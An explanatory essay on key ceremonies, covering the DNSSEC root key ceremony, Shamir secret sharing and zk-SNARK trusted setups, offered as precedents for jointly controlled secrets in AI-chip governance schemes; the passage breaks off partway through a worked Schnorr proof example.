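# Multinational key ceremonies as precedents for jointly generated root secrets

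## What a root secret is and what a key ceremony can show

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for creating or using an important cryptographic key. Organisations hold these ceremonies when many people will rely on a secret but few of them will be present. The secret is usually a root secret, one from which trust in many other keys or devices derives. The fullest public records are of ceremonies for the key at the top of the internet's Domain Name System (DNS) and of "trusted setups", which produce parameters for a type of cryptographic proof. More recently, researchers who study agreements between states on artificial intelligence have sketched schemes in which several governments would share control over secrets inside computer chips. The older ceremonies are the nearest precedents for these schemes.

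### Keys, signatures and trust anchors

Most root secrets are private keys. A private key is a very large number that its owner keeps secret. It is paired with a public key, which the owner shares freely, and nobody knows a practical way to compute the private key from the public one. The owner can use the private key to compute a signature on a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file.

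A phone's software update shows how a digital signature works. The manufacturer computes a signature on the new version of the operating system with the company's private key and sends out both. Every phone leaves the factory with the company's public key, which it uses to check the signature before installing the update. If even one character of the file has changed on the way, the check fails and the phone rejects the file. According to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a signature gives assurance about who signed the data and whether anyone altered it, and it keeps the signer from credibly denying having signed. The entry does not list secrecy, and anyone who intercepts the update can read it.

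MDN's *Digital signature*, a reference page for web developers, describes two ways this can fail. An attacker may obtain the private key and sign a malicious update, which every phone will install. Or an attacker may get the wrong public key into the phone, which will then accept the attacker's own signatures.

The public key in the phone is a trust anchor, a public key that users accept without further proof and check everything else against. Other public keys can arrive with a certificate, a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given person or device. The signer's key may need a certificate too, but the chain must end at a key that is trusted without one. According to NIST's *trust anchor* entry, a device trusts this key because someone built it into the hardware or software or delivered it by a separate secure route. Since the anchor cannot be verified by a signature from another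 key, confidence in it has to come from what people know about how its owner made and guarded the matching private key.

The manufacturer would normally keep that private half in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that generates keys, stores them and signs with them without releasing them. NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* entry describes the protection as "tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant". The manufacturer sends the update to the HSM, which returns a signature. An attacker who broke into the company's network might get a few malicious files signed while the break-in lasted, but should not be able to take the key.

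### How a chip proves its identity

In the phone example, a device checks its maker. Attestation works in the opposite direction. A chip signs a statement about what it is and what software it runs, for someone far away who cannot inspect the chip.

The preparation takes place at the factory. *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) describes the usual steps: a random number generator creates a private key for each chip, an algorithm computes the matching public key, and a trusted authority signs that public key to make a certificate. The private key goes into protected storage on the chip. More generally, a chip holds a unique device secret from which its own keys derive. The root of trust is the part of the chip that everything else on it, including the keys, relies on for security. One definition in NIST's *roots of trust* entry is "A starting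 point that is implicitly trusted."

Once the chip is in use, a typical exchange goes like this:

1. The chip starts up, and its root of trust computes a fingerprint of the firmware, the low-level software that runs first.
2. The distant party sends a random number that it has never used before, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.
3. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint and the random number, using a key that only it should hold.
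4. The distant party, or a service acting for it, checks the signature, checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip's key, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions.

Internet standards engineers have settled names for these pieces. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, the signed report is "Evidence", the manufacturer's certificate is an "Endorsement", and the "Verifier" uses the Endorsement to assess the Evidence. Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, already has keys fused into it at manufacture, verifies signed firmware at start-up, and supports remote attestation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

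The exchange depends on one claim in the manufacturer's certificate, that the private key exists only inside this chip. The distant party cannot test this claim. In key injection, a common factory practice, someone generates the key outside the chip and then writes it in. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from a research group that works on blockchains, rejects the practice because whoever generates the key can keep a copy. Generating the key inside the chip is better, but Birkholz and colleagues say only that the problem "may lessen", because somebody must still make sure that the public key the manufacturer certifies came from that chip. Otherwise, an attacker could get a certificate for their own key.

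### Three questions to ask of any root secret

Flashbots notes that a bad key is harder to detect than a bad circuit. A malicious circuit is physical, so an inspector with a good enough microscope might find it. A key that somebody copied before it went into the chip may show no sign of the copying, and the copy signs exactly as well as the original. People who rely on a root secret therefore cannot learn its history by examining it, and have to ask three separate questions about the arrangements around it.

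Anyone who has had the chance to copy a root secret since it was created could know it, including the person who chose it, the designer of the machine that generated it, and the technician who carried the backup. This knowledge is permanent, so revoking someone's building pass does nothing about a copy they have already made.

A person may be able to use a key to obtain signatures without ever learning it, as the operator of a hardware security module (HSM) does. For many purposes this is as dangerous as knowing the key, since a forged update does the same damage either way. However, the organisation can at least take away the operator's access.

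A firm may do everything right when it generates a root secret in private, yet have only its own account to show an outsider how the secret was created.

The answer to one of these questions can be good while the answers to the others are bad. For example, a company with a good HSM may own a key that no one has ever seen, even though a single manager can order any signature and customers must rely on the company's own account of the whole arrangement.

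A key ceremony mostly helps answer the last of these questions. The operators write the script beforehand, bring in witnesses, film the ceremony and keep a log. For the keys behind electronic passports, the people in the room typically include a lawyer, a notary and camera operators. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) operates the DNS root key, and its *DNSSEC Information* page provides the public with the scripts, audit logs and photographs of each ceremony. Witnesses can confirm that the operators followed the script, that the computer had no network connection, and that the public key on the screen is the one users later receive. They cannot see what the circuits inside the machine are doing, so the film would look the same if the machine kept a hidden copy of the private key. A ceremony therefore replaces a bare assurance with acts that people can observe, and its value depends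 on how tightly those acts limit what anyone could have done out of sight.

### Splitting a secret

The obvious remedy for a single untrustworthy keeper is to have several keepers. The classic method comes from the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir, whose *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, this takes at least 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each scientist one number.

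Take the smallest interesting case, in which any two of three people can recover a secret and one person alone learns nothing. Let the secret be 7. Pick a slope at random, say 4, and draw the straight line *y* = 7 + 4*x*. The line meets the vertical axis at the secret. Give each person the height of the line at one point:

| Person | *x* | 7 + 4*x* | Share (remainder after dividing by 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
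| Ana | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Ben | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Chen | 3 | 19 | 6 |

Two points determine a line. From the plain heights, Ana and Chen can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step, so the secret, one step back from Ana's point, is 11 − 4 = 7.

The last column is there because ordinary whole-number shares leak information about the secret. Ben, holding 15 at *x* = 2, could reason that adding two equal steps to the secret gave an odd number, so the secret must be odd. Shamir therefore does the arithmetic as if on a clock with a prime number of hours, here 13, and picks the slope at random from 0 to 12, with each value equally likely. Ben's share is now 2, and each of the thirteen possible secrets has exactly one slope that would have given him that share. A secret of 8 goes with a slope of 10, since 8 + 20 = 28, which is 2 on the clock. All thirteen secrets remain equally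 likely, so Ben has learned nothing. Ana and Chen can still recover the secret, because the difference between their shares is 6 − 11 = −5, or 8 on the clock, and half of that gives the slope, 4, as before. Real keys use primes dozens of digits long, and a rule that requires *k* people instead of two replaces the line with a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

This arrangement is a threshold scheme, or *k*-of-*n* rule, in which any *k* of the *n* shareholders can act and fewer cannot. Shamir thought it ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and saw that the choice of numbers is political. If everyone must agree, any member can paralyse the group by refusing. With a lower threshold, a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can still block it. Members can also hold different numbers of shares. In one of his examples, a company requires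 three shares to sign a cheque and gives its president three, each vice-president two and every other executive one.

The rule does not settle who knew the secret at the start. Whoever chose the 7 and drew the line knows it without needing a share. In *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, Ingemarsson and Simmons complained that every scheme up to then was "autocratic", because each depended on one party, a person or a device, whom all the participants trusted unconditionally to pick the secret and deal out the pieces. In Shamir's design, the machine that signs cheques also has access to the whole key, because it briefly rebuilds the key when three executives sign, then destroys it.

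Participants can do without the dealer by making the secret together. *Mutually Trusted Authority-Free Secret Sharing Schemes* describes protocols in which each participant generates their own share and passes information about it to the others over secure channels. A toy example shows why nobody needs to know the resulting secret. Ana, Ben and Chen each pick a number on a 13-hour clock and tell no one. If they pick 5, 12 and 3, the secret is the sum, 20, which is 7 on the clock. If Ana and Ben conspire, they know that their numbers add up to 4 on the clock, but Chen's number could be anything, so the secret could be too. This is the one-honest-participant guarantee, which means that the secret stays unknown if at least one contributor chose a random share and destroyed or protected it.

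Both methods involve several people and a secret that no one of them holds, but they require different numbers of people to be honest. Under the 2-of-3 rule, any two people can collude to recover the secret, so its safety depends on at least two of the three refusing. In general, *n* − *k* + 1 people must refuse. With the sum, one is enough, however many contributors there are. But the sum can't be recovered unless every contributor supplies their number, which suits a secret that everyone wants destroyed, as in a trusted setup, and is a serious problem for a key that has to sign something next year. A group can combine the two methods by creating a key jointly, with no dealer, and finishing with *k*-of-*n* shares of it. One honest person is then no longer enough, because any *k* of them can pool their shares and learn the key, even if everyone else was honest during the ceremony.

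A contributor who means well but uses a random number generator that a rival has tampered with does not count as "honest" here, because its share is not random for this purpose.

### Why rival governments might want a joint secret

Interest in applying this to chips comes from a problem in arms control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that states may be unwilling to limit their own advanced AI if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same. One of the six verification approaches they describe uses the security features already built into AI chips to record the chips' activity, so that inspectors could analyse the records without seeing the models themselves. They list the untrusted supplier among the severe security challenges for this approach.

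Suppose two rival states agree to limits, and a firm in one of them makes the chips that both use. If that firm, or its government, kept copies of the chips' private keys, it could sign false reports that its own data centres were obeying the rules. It could also forge a report that the other side had cheated, or pose as a genuine chip and receive confidential data meant for one. Even a false suspicion would do harm, because the firm cannot prove that it kept no copy. If the other state makes its own chips, the first state has the same reason to be suspicious.

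Some proposed designs would give several governments joint control over AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a proposal for chips that would run only with a current operating licence, approved by all, or a majority, of a fixed set of governments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate processor to each AI chip, with rules that a quorum of states could set and update. It acknowledges that for all sides to trust such devices, they would have to be fully open source, auditable, and resistant to tampering even by states. These proposals mostly set rules for who can use a secret. They leave open who could know it, so governments could still fear that someone had kept a copy.

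None of this is close to happening. A companion study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), predicts that nothing similar will happen unless major governments become convinced that AI is dangerous enough to warrant it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a hostile state with physical possession of the chip. Still, the DNS ceremonies and the trusted setups have given strangers reasons to rely on secrets they did not make. It is unclear whether those reasons would hold if rival governments took part and the secrets were the ones behind a chip's root of trust.

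## How the DNS root key is made, guarded and used

The DNS translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A program called a resolver finds each address by asking a series of servers, starting with those that publish the root zone, the list of where to ask about .org, .jp and every other top-level domain. In the original design, nothing stopped an attacker from sending back a false address. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to the DNS, addresses this with signatures. The root's operators sign a fingerprint of the key for .org, the operators of .org sign a fingerprint of the key for example.org, and so on. A resolver that checks these signatures needs only one trust anchor, the public half of the root key-signing key (root KSK).

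Two organisations share the signing. Verisign, an American company, maintains the root zone and signs it every day with a zone-signing key, which it replaces each quarter. The root key-signing key (KSK) signs only the short set of public keys at the root, including Verisign's. A resolver uses the root KSK to check Verisign's key, then uses Verisign's key to check the root zone. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit based in California, is responsible for the root KSK. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers operates the key under the IANA name, following IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025).

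Verisign can run the root zone for a quarter on one batch of signatures from the key signing key (KSK), so IANA needs the KSK only about four times a year. According to an ICANN system description, the equipment otherwise stays powered off inside secure containers.

### The people and what each of them holds

IANA keeps copies of the root KSK at two facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access among the following roles:

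| Role | Number | What the person holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 per facility | A guard key, needed to open any officer's safe deposit box |
| Internal witness | At least 2 per facility | Nothing, but must accompany the administrator and attest to what happened |
| Controller of the equipment safe | 2 per facility | The combination of the safe containing the HSMs |
| Controller of the credentials safe | 2 per facility | The combination of the safe containing the officers' boxes |
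| Crypto officer | 7 per facility | The key to one safe deposit box, which contains the officer's smartcards |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 in total | A smartcard with one share of the key that decrypts the backups |

The administrators and internal witnesses are staff. An administrator or witness may serve both facilities, but a safe controller or crypto officer may serve only one.

The 14 crypto officers and seven recovery key share holders are trusted community representatives (TCRs), outside volunteers who help unlock, witness or recover the root KSK. Under IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, nobody from ICANN, Public Technical Identifiers or Verisign can be one. TCRs receive no salary but can claim travel costs and a stipend. IANA picks them from applicants, aiming for a spread of countries and backgrounds, and keeps about ten more in reserve. IANA therefore chooses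 the outsiders who watch over the key it runs, and it doesn't publish its discussions of the candidates.

A crypto officer attends one or two ceremonies a year. Recovery key share holders usually do not attend. IANA asks them, in *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, to prove once a year that they still have their card, and to bring it to a ceremony every five years for testing or replacement. Both groups must be ready to travel to an emergency ceremony at two or three days' notice.

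Using the key takes three of the seven officers at a facility. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of the seven people who hold shares of it.

### One ceremony from start to finish

On 12 November 2026, IANA held its 63rd root KSK ceremony in Culpeper to sign the keys for the first quarter of 2027. An ordinary signing ceremony goes like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign creates a key signing request, a file containing the public keys for the coming quarter, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains. It sends the file to IANA over a secure connection.
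2. On the day, the administrator and an internal witness enter the ceremony room and then the safe room. The rules forbid either of them to be in these rooms alone, and staff escort the crypto officers, auditors and guests.
3. One controller opens the equipment safe, and staff take out an HSM. Another opens the credentials safe. Each officer's box opens with two keys, the administrator's guard key and the officer's own. Inside is a numbered tamper-evident bag holding the officer's smartcards.
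4. The administrator sets the clock on the signing computer by hand. The computer has no network connection, so files go in and out on removable media.
5. Three officers insert their cards into the HSM one at a time, with a PIN. They have to stay for as long as the HSM is active.
6. A Verisign representative, in the room or on a loudspeaker phone, reads out a hash of the request, a short string that would change if anyone had altered the file. The participants compare it with the hash of the file they are about to sign. Alternatively, the computer can verify proof that links the request to the previous quarter's.
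7. The HSM signs, and staff copy the signatures to portable media for Verisign.
8. Officers insert cards again to deactivate the HSM. At a community representative's suggestion, ICANN added the option of using cards that had not taken part in the unlocking, which also tests that they work.

Every card has the same PIN, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes it as 11223344. The PIN therefore protects nothing by itself, and the cards' security depends on the boxes, bags and people around them.

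IANA divides each quarter into nine slots of about ten days and uses the HSM to sign a separate key set for each. The signatures are valid for 21 days so that those for neighbouring slots overlap. Each ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the start of the quarter it covers.

In November the HSM produced four alternative sets of signatures for the quarter. According to the logs listed on IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), one set moves a root key change to its next phase, one extends the current phase, and two back out of the change. The signing runs began between 19:25 and 19:39 UTC, in a ceremony that started at 18:00. Verisign can therefore switch sets during the quarter without anyone reopening the safes.

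IANA publishes the planned script, the script with the participants' annotations, footage from three audit cameras, and logs from the signing computer and the HSM. It also publishes the signing computer's operating system and a hash for checking the download. For the November ceremony, it added the same kind of record for an HSM's acceptance test. Anyone with several gigabytes of space and a few hours can compare the plan with what happened.

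An accounting firm also audits the operation every year, examining the physical controls, the handling of keys and signatures, and IANA's disclosures. The firm must be independent of ICANN, Verisign and Verisign's own auditor. IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root KSK without exceptions, for the period ending 30 November 2025. This is good evidence that IANA follows its own rules, but a committee of ICANN and Public Technical Identifiers staff writes those rules, and the audited organisation pays for the audit.

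### How the key comes into existence

IANA creates a new root KSK in one HSM at one facility. Once three officers have unlocked the HSM, staff instruct it to generate the key. They announce the public key's fingerprint to the witnesses and export the public key. The private key leaves the HSM only as an encrypted backup. Staff restore the backup onto the other HSMs in the building, then send copies to the other facility.

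Couriers carry these copies in sealed bags that all of them have initialled, and should not travel together. If anyone loses track of a copy on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service. IANA cannot publish a new key as a trust anchor until every copy has arrived, so an accident in transit would affect only a key that nobody relies on yet.

IANA generated the current key, KSK-2024, on 26 April 2024, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024) includes the log. On 17 July, staff in California brought in two backup HSMs containing the key, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54* (2024).

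Another key encrypts the backups. IANA calls it the storage master key on its older HSMs and the domain key on its newer ones. An HSM generates this key too, then uses Shamir's method to split it into seven shares, any five of which can reconstruct it. The recovery key share holders take their shares away and store them in bank boxes or similar places.

The HSM's own random number generator determines the root KSK. The officers' cards authorise the HSM to generate the key, but the community representatives contribute no randomness to it.

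IANA checks the generated key. An RSA key, the type in use now, starts from two large secret prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. The checks include a test that the chance of either number not being prime is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a check of another number in the public key. But these tests can't show whether somebody could have predicted the primes. If the manufacturer had rigged the generator to produce primes that the manufacturer could work out later, the key would still pass.

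### What it would take to misuse the key

Suppose a group of insiders wants to sign its own zone-signing key with the root KSK. With that signature, it could forge answers from the root for any resolver whose traffic it could intercept. To get the signature through the ordinary procedure, the group would need seven people: an administrator, an internal witness, a controller for each of the two safes and three crypto officers.

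IANA estimates the chance of finding such a group at less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. This estimate can be reconstructed. With two people in each of the four staff-side roles, the chance that at least one in a given role is dishonest is 1 − 0.95², or about 0.0975. The chance that this is true of all four roles is 0.0975⁴, or about 0.00009. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.0038. Multiplying the last two probabilities gives roughly one in three million for each facility.

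This calculation treats each person's dishonesty as independent of everyone else's. That is reasonable for bribery or personal grudges, but much less so for pressure from an employer or a government, which can reach many people at once. If a single order made everyone on the staff side collude, only the officers would stand in the way, and the chance of finding three dishonest ones is about one in 270. If the same government could also pressure the officers, that figure would no longer apply.

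There is also a shorter route, because the officers' smartcards stay in IANA's own safes and each officer takes away only a metal key. Four insiders in staff-side roles, who already know the PIN, could in principle open both safes, drill into three of the boxes and take the cards. Cameras, access logs, torn bags and ruined locks would expose them, unless they also controlled the recordings and could replace the boxes. The HSM requires three cards, but only the building's security and the paperwork enforce the rule that those cards belong to three outsiders.

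A group that had tampered with the signing computer might not need to break in. During a ceremony with honest officers, the computer could send the HSM an extra set of keys to sign and display nothing unusual. IANA defends against this by having outsiders review its signing software and by publishing the operating system. It also publishes the HSM's log, which might reveal an unexpected signature afterwards.

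The root KSK ceremony doesn't prevent misuse of Verisign's zone-signing key. Anyone who controls that key can sign false root data without any crypto officers present for as long as the key remains in a signed key set. IANA does bar people who help control either the KSK or the zone-signing key from helping control the other.

### What it would take to know the key

A person who knows the private key can sign anything, anywhere, without opening a safe. One way to learn it would be to decrypt the backups. Five of the seven share holders could rebuild the key that encrypts the backups, but reaching the encrypted copies also takes an administrator, an internal witness and a controller of the equipment safe. At IANA's assumed dishonesty rate of 5%, the chance of finding eight such people willing to collude is less than one in a hundred million.

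The key could also be compromised without any conspiracy among the people in the room, if the HSM's maker, or someone who had tampered with its design, had made its random numbers predictable. IANA buys the machines directly from the manufacturer, ships them in tamper-evident bags, checks serial numbers and films the acceptance tests. It also requires certification, completed or in progress, against a US government security standard for cryptographic hardware. These steps make it hard for an attacker to swap in a fake HSM, but they offer much less protection against a flaw already present in every genuine one.

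Thales now supplies the HSMs for both of the root's keys. IANA uses its Luna modules for KSK-2024, and Verisign announced that it would sign the root zone with Thales hardware from 1 July 2025 (Wessels, 2025, *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*). A weakness common to both products could therefore expose both keys, even though separate organisations guard them.

The root key ceremony lacks the one-honest-participant guarantee. When Ana, Ben and Chen added their secret numbers, Chen's random choice was enough to protect the total from the other two, but an honest crypto officer can't protect the root KSK this way. If the generator were rigged, its maker would know the key even if all 21 community representatives were honest. Each working HSM also contains the whole key, so this isn't a threshold signing scheme, in which no device has all of it.

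The community representatives have power over access, to different degrees. Three of a facility's seven officers can unlock the HSM, so five must refuse to prevent it. Three of the seven share holders can prevent a recovery by withholding their cards. A single honest witness can also make a difference by noticing a problem and telling people about it.

Using the root KSK therefore normally takes several people with different roles, and the ceremony leaves a record that the public can inspect. Whether anyone secretly knows the key depends on the HSM, its manufacturer and the backups, and no single honest participant can rule it out.

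### Failures, delays and changes of key

In February 2020, a faulty lock kept staff out of one of the safes in El Segundo, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days until they could get in. The delay did not interrupt the DNS, because each ceremony takes place weeks before anyone needs its signatures.

The pandemic was harder to plan around, since the ceremonies depend on people from many countries flying to California or Virginia. For a time, according to an ICANN article, people could attend only remotely, so someone on site had to turn the officers' safe deposit box keys for them. This was sensible in the circumstances, but it weakened the separation between ICANN's staff and the outsiders who are supposed to check them.

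On 7 April 2020 IANA also changed its policy so that, in a disaster, one ceremony could produce signatures for later quarters. IANA must keep these signatures locked away and release them to Verisign only as their dates approach. Under the current rules, IANA's management can approve departures from the usual controls during a disaster, provided it documents and announces them. Management could therefore waive the three-officer rule in an emergency.

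A supplier's decision delayed the replacement of the root key. IANA generated a successor, KSK-2023, on 27 April 2023, but then learned that the manufacturer of its HSMs would stop making them. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) proposed moving to the Thales model and starting again with a new key. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* now lists KSK-2023 as abandoned. IANA generated another key almost exactly a year later. The old key, KSK-2017, stayed in service for eight years, although the Practice Statement schedules a change after five years, or sooner if required.

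Changing the key, called a rollover, is delicate because resolvers worldwide must replace their trust anchor. IANA published KSK-2024 on 11 January 2025, 21 months before using it. Resolvers with automatic updating watch for a new key signed by the current one and accept it after 30 days. Trust in the new key therefore depends partly on the old one. An attacker who had secretly learned KSK-2017 and controlled a resolver's traffic for a month might have been able to make the resolver accept a false successor.

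Shortly before the switch, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send back data had adopted KSK-2024. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026), a checklist for network operators, told them to make sure their resolvers made the switch. Software in which AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration might not do so, according to *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026).

KSK-2024 took over on 11 October 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. The problems reported on public forums were minor. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes an administrator whose mail had stopped moving on servers running older versions of Ubuntu,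 and the owner of an Asus router whose firmware recognised only the old key.

In the next step, due on 11 January 2027, IANA will publish KSK-2017 marked as revoked so that resolvers stop trusting it. It plans to remove the key from the root zone on 22 March. The only earlier rollover, in 2018, went smoothly on the day, but requests for the root's keys at the servers Verisign runs later climbed to 75 times their previous level and made up about 7% of all traffic there, according to CircleID's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019). The surge lasted until about the time IANA removed the old key in March 2019. Operators will presumably watch for a similar surge this time.

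After removing a key, IANA is supposed to destroy every copy of the private half and keep no archive. It publishes evidence of some of this work. For example, staff destroyed two old HSMs in August 2026, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes a certificate for the destruction of their critical components. The certificate covers only those two machines, so it can't rule out an unrecorded copy of a key.

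IANA intends to change keys every three years from now on, and the next change will also bring a new type of signature. ICANN's *Summary Report Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) describes a move from RSA to ECDSA P-256, an elliptic-curve method whose much shorter signatures make DNS responses smaller. Both kinds of key would sign for about two years, making responses larger during the overlap, so ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) calls for shortening Verisign's RSA zone-signing key first. Domain Brief reports that ICANN will adopt the proposal unchanged, generate the ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029. IANA's existing Thales modules can generate the new key, so its randomness would again come from inside one machine.

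## How a trusted setup produces a secret that nobody knows

A trusted setup only has to produce some public numbers, called parameters, which the contributors compute from a secret. Nobody needs the secret once the parameters exist, so everyone can destroy whatever would help to reconstruct it. IANA's DNSSEC ceremonies have to produce a working private key, which one machine generates and which is needed again every quarter. For this reason, *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau that lists more than forty trusted setups, leaves out the DNSSEC ceremonies.

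### Why some proofs need a secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Users of the cryptocurrency Zcash, for example, can prove that a payment is valid while hiding the sender, recipient and amount. Many blockchains use a type called a zk-SNARK, which stays short and quick to check even if the statement it proves involves millions of steps.

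Software that makes these proofs turns the statement into polynomials, expressions such as *x*² + 2*x* + 5 but with thousands or millions of terms. If the statement is true, the polynomials satisfy a certain equation at every value of *x*. If it is false, they can satisfy the equation at only a few values. The verifier checks the equation at just one value, called τ (tau), without reading the polynomials. There are so many possible values that a dishonest prover who doesn't know τ has almost no chance of passing. A prover who knows τ can construct polynomials that satisfy the equation there but not elsewhere.

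If the prover and verifier could exchange messages, the verifier could pick τ after the prover had fixed the polynomials. But a proof on a blockchain is a single message that thousands of computers check, so τ has to be chosen beforehand and encoded so that everyone can use it without learning its value.

Some proof systems need no such secret. Their public parameters are random and have no hidden pattern, and Wang and colleagues consider them obviously better for security. These systems do worse on speed and size. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, explains in *How do trusted setups work?* (2022) that a verifier must process every parameter when the parameters have no pattern, so the work grows with the length of the polynomial. When a single hidden number links the parameters, the work stays the same for a polynomial of any length.

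That hidden number is the trapdoor. Anyone who knew it could prove false statements, and the forged proofs would pass every check. In Zcash, a forger could use it to create money without anyone noticing, but not to find out who had paid whom. *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol*, a post from Electric Coin Company, the firm that developed Zcash, describes privacy as unconditional in this sense. *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK* (Bowe, Gabizon and Green, 2017) reports that privacy survives even if all the participants in the setup are malicious.

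### The powers of tau

The usual parameters are a list called a powers-of-tau string. It starts from a group, a set of elements that stays closed when you multiply them together, and a generator *g*, whose powers run through the whole group. The string is

*g*^τ, *g*^(τ²), *g*^(τ³), …, *g*^(τᵏ).

Computing *g*^τ from τ is easy, but recovering τ from *g*^τ is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it in a well-chosen group. The string therefore lets people calculate with τ without learning it. To evaluate *x*² + 2*x* + 5 at τ, a prover takes the second element, multiplies it by the square of the first, and multiplies the result by *g*⁵ to get *g*^(τ² + 2τ + 5). The length of the string limits how complicated a statement the prover can handle.

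One trusted person could pick τ, publish the string and promise to forget τ. With several contributors, nobody has to make that promise for everyone. The string starts with every element equal to *g*, which corresponds to τ = 1, and each contributor in turn does the following:

1. Contributor *j* takes the current string and picks a random share, τⱼ.
2. They raise the *i*-th element to the power τⱼⁱ, so the first element goes to the power τⱼ, the second to τⱼ², and so on.
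3. They publish the new string and destroy the share.

If the old secret was τ, the *i*-th element changes from *g*^(τⁱ) to *g*^((τ × τⱼ)ⁱ), so the new string is the one for the secret τ × τⱼ. After *m* contributors, the secret is the product τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₘ, which nobody had to calculate. Contributors send each other only the strings, not their shares.

### A setup small enough to do by hand

Ana, Ben and Chen, who added their secret numbers on a 13-hour clock earlier, can run this setup modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The generator is 2. Its powers go 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1 and then repeat, so the group has 11 elements and exponents behave like hours on an 11-hour clock. The string has two elements.

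| Contributor | Share | Calculation | New pair | Secret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (2, 2) | 1 |
| Ana | 3 | 2³ and 2⁹ | (8, 6) | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 8⁵ and 6²⁵ | (16, 9) | 15, or 4 on the clock |
| Chen | 2 | 16² and 9⁴ | (3, 6) | 30, or 8 on the clock |

The final secret is 8. As a check, 2⁸ is 256, which leaves a remainder of 3. The secret squared is 64, or 9 on the clock, and 2⁹ leaves a remainder of 6.

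This group is small enough to show a forgery. Suppose a prover commits to the polynomial *x*² + 2*x* + 5 by publishing its value at the secret point. The prover computes this from the pair (3, 6) as 6 × 3² × 2⁵, which leaves 3. Someone who knows that τ is 8 can see that the polynomial *x* also has the value 8 at that point, so its published value is 3 too. The forger can publish 3, claim to have committed to one polynomial, and later claim it was the other. Anyone who found two such polynomials could also work out τ. These two differ by *x*² + *x* + 5, which is zero on the 11-hour clock only at 2 and 8, and the string rules out 2. Finding two such polynomials is therefore about as hard as finding τ.

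Finding τ is easy in the toy group because there are only ten possible secrets, and anyone can raise 2 to each power until the result is 3. BLS12-381, an elliptic curve that several real setups use, gives a group of about 2²⁵⁵ elements. The best general methods for solving a discrete logarithm in a group that size take about 2¹²⁷ steps, roughly the square root of the number of elements. A billion computers, each taking a trillion steps a second, would need several billion years.

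This protection is weaker than the one Ana, Ben and Chen had when they added their numbers. They published nothing in that example, so two conspirators had no information about the total, however long they spent on it. Here the published string completely determines the secret. If Ana and Chen conspire, they know that the secret is 6 times Ben's share, and only the amount of computation required stops them from finding his share.

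### Three checks on every contribution

A contributor might not follow the rule, so everyone must be able to check the new string without seeing the share. *Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes how to check that the contributor knows the share linking the old string to the new one, that the new string has the right structure, and that the share is not zero.

Without the knowledge check, the last contributor could throw away everyone else's work. Chen could ignore the pair (16, 9), pick 7, and publish (13, 9), which is a valid string for the secret 7. Bottinelli (2020), in *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*, points out that nobody could tell from the result. So Chen has to prove that he knows a number *r* for which the new first element equals the old one to the power *r*. He can't do this for a secret he picked himself if Ana or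 Ben contributed an honest share. If he knew both *r* and the new secret, he could divide the new secret by *r* and get the old secret, which the honest share hides from him.

The proof must not reveal the share. Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues (2022), in *Powers-of-Tau to the People*, use a standard method called a Schnorr proof. With Chen's honest share of 2, which turned 16 into 3, it could go like this:

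1. Chen picks another random number, say 6, and publishes 16⁶, which leaves 4.
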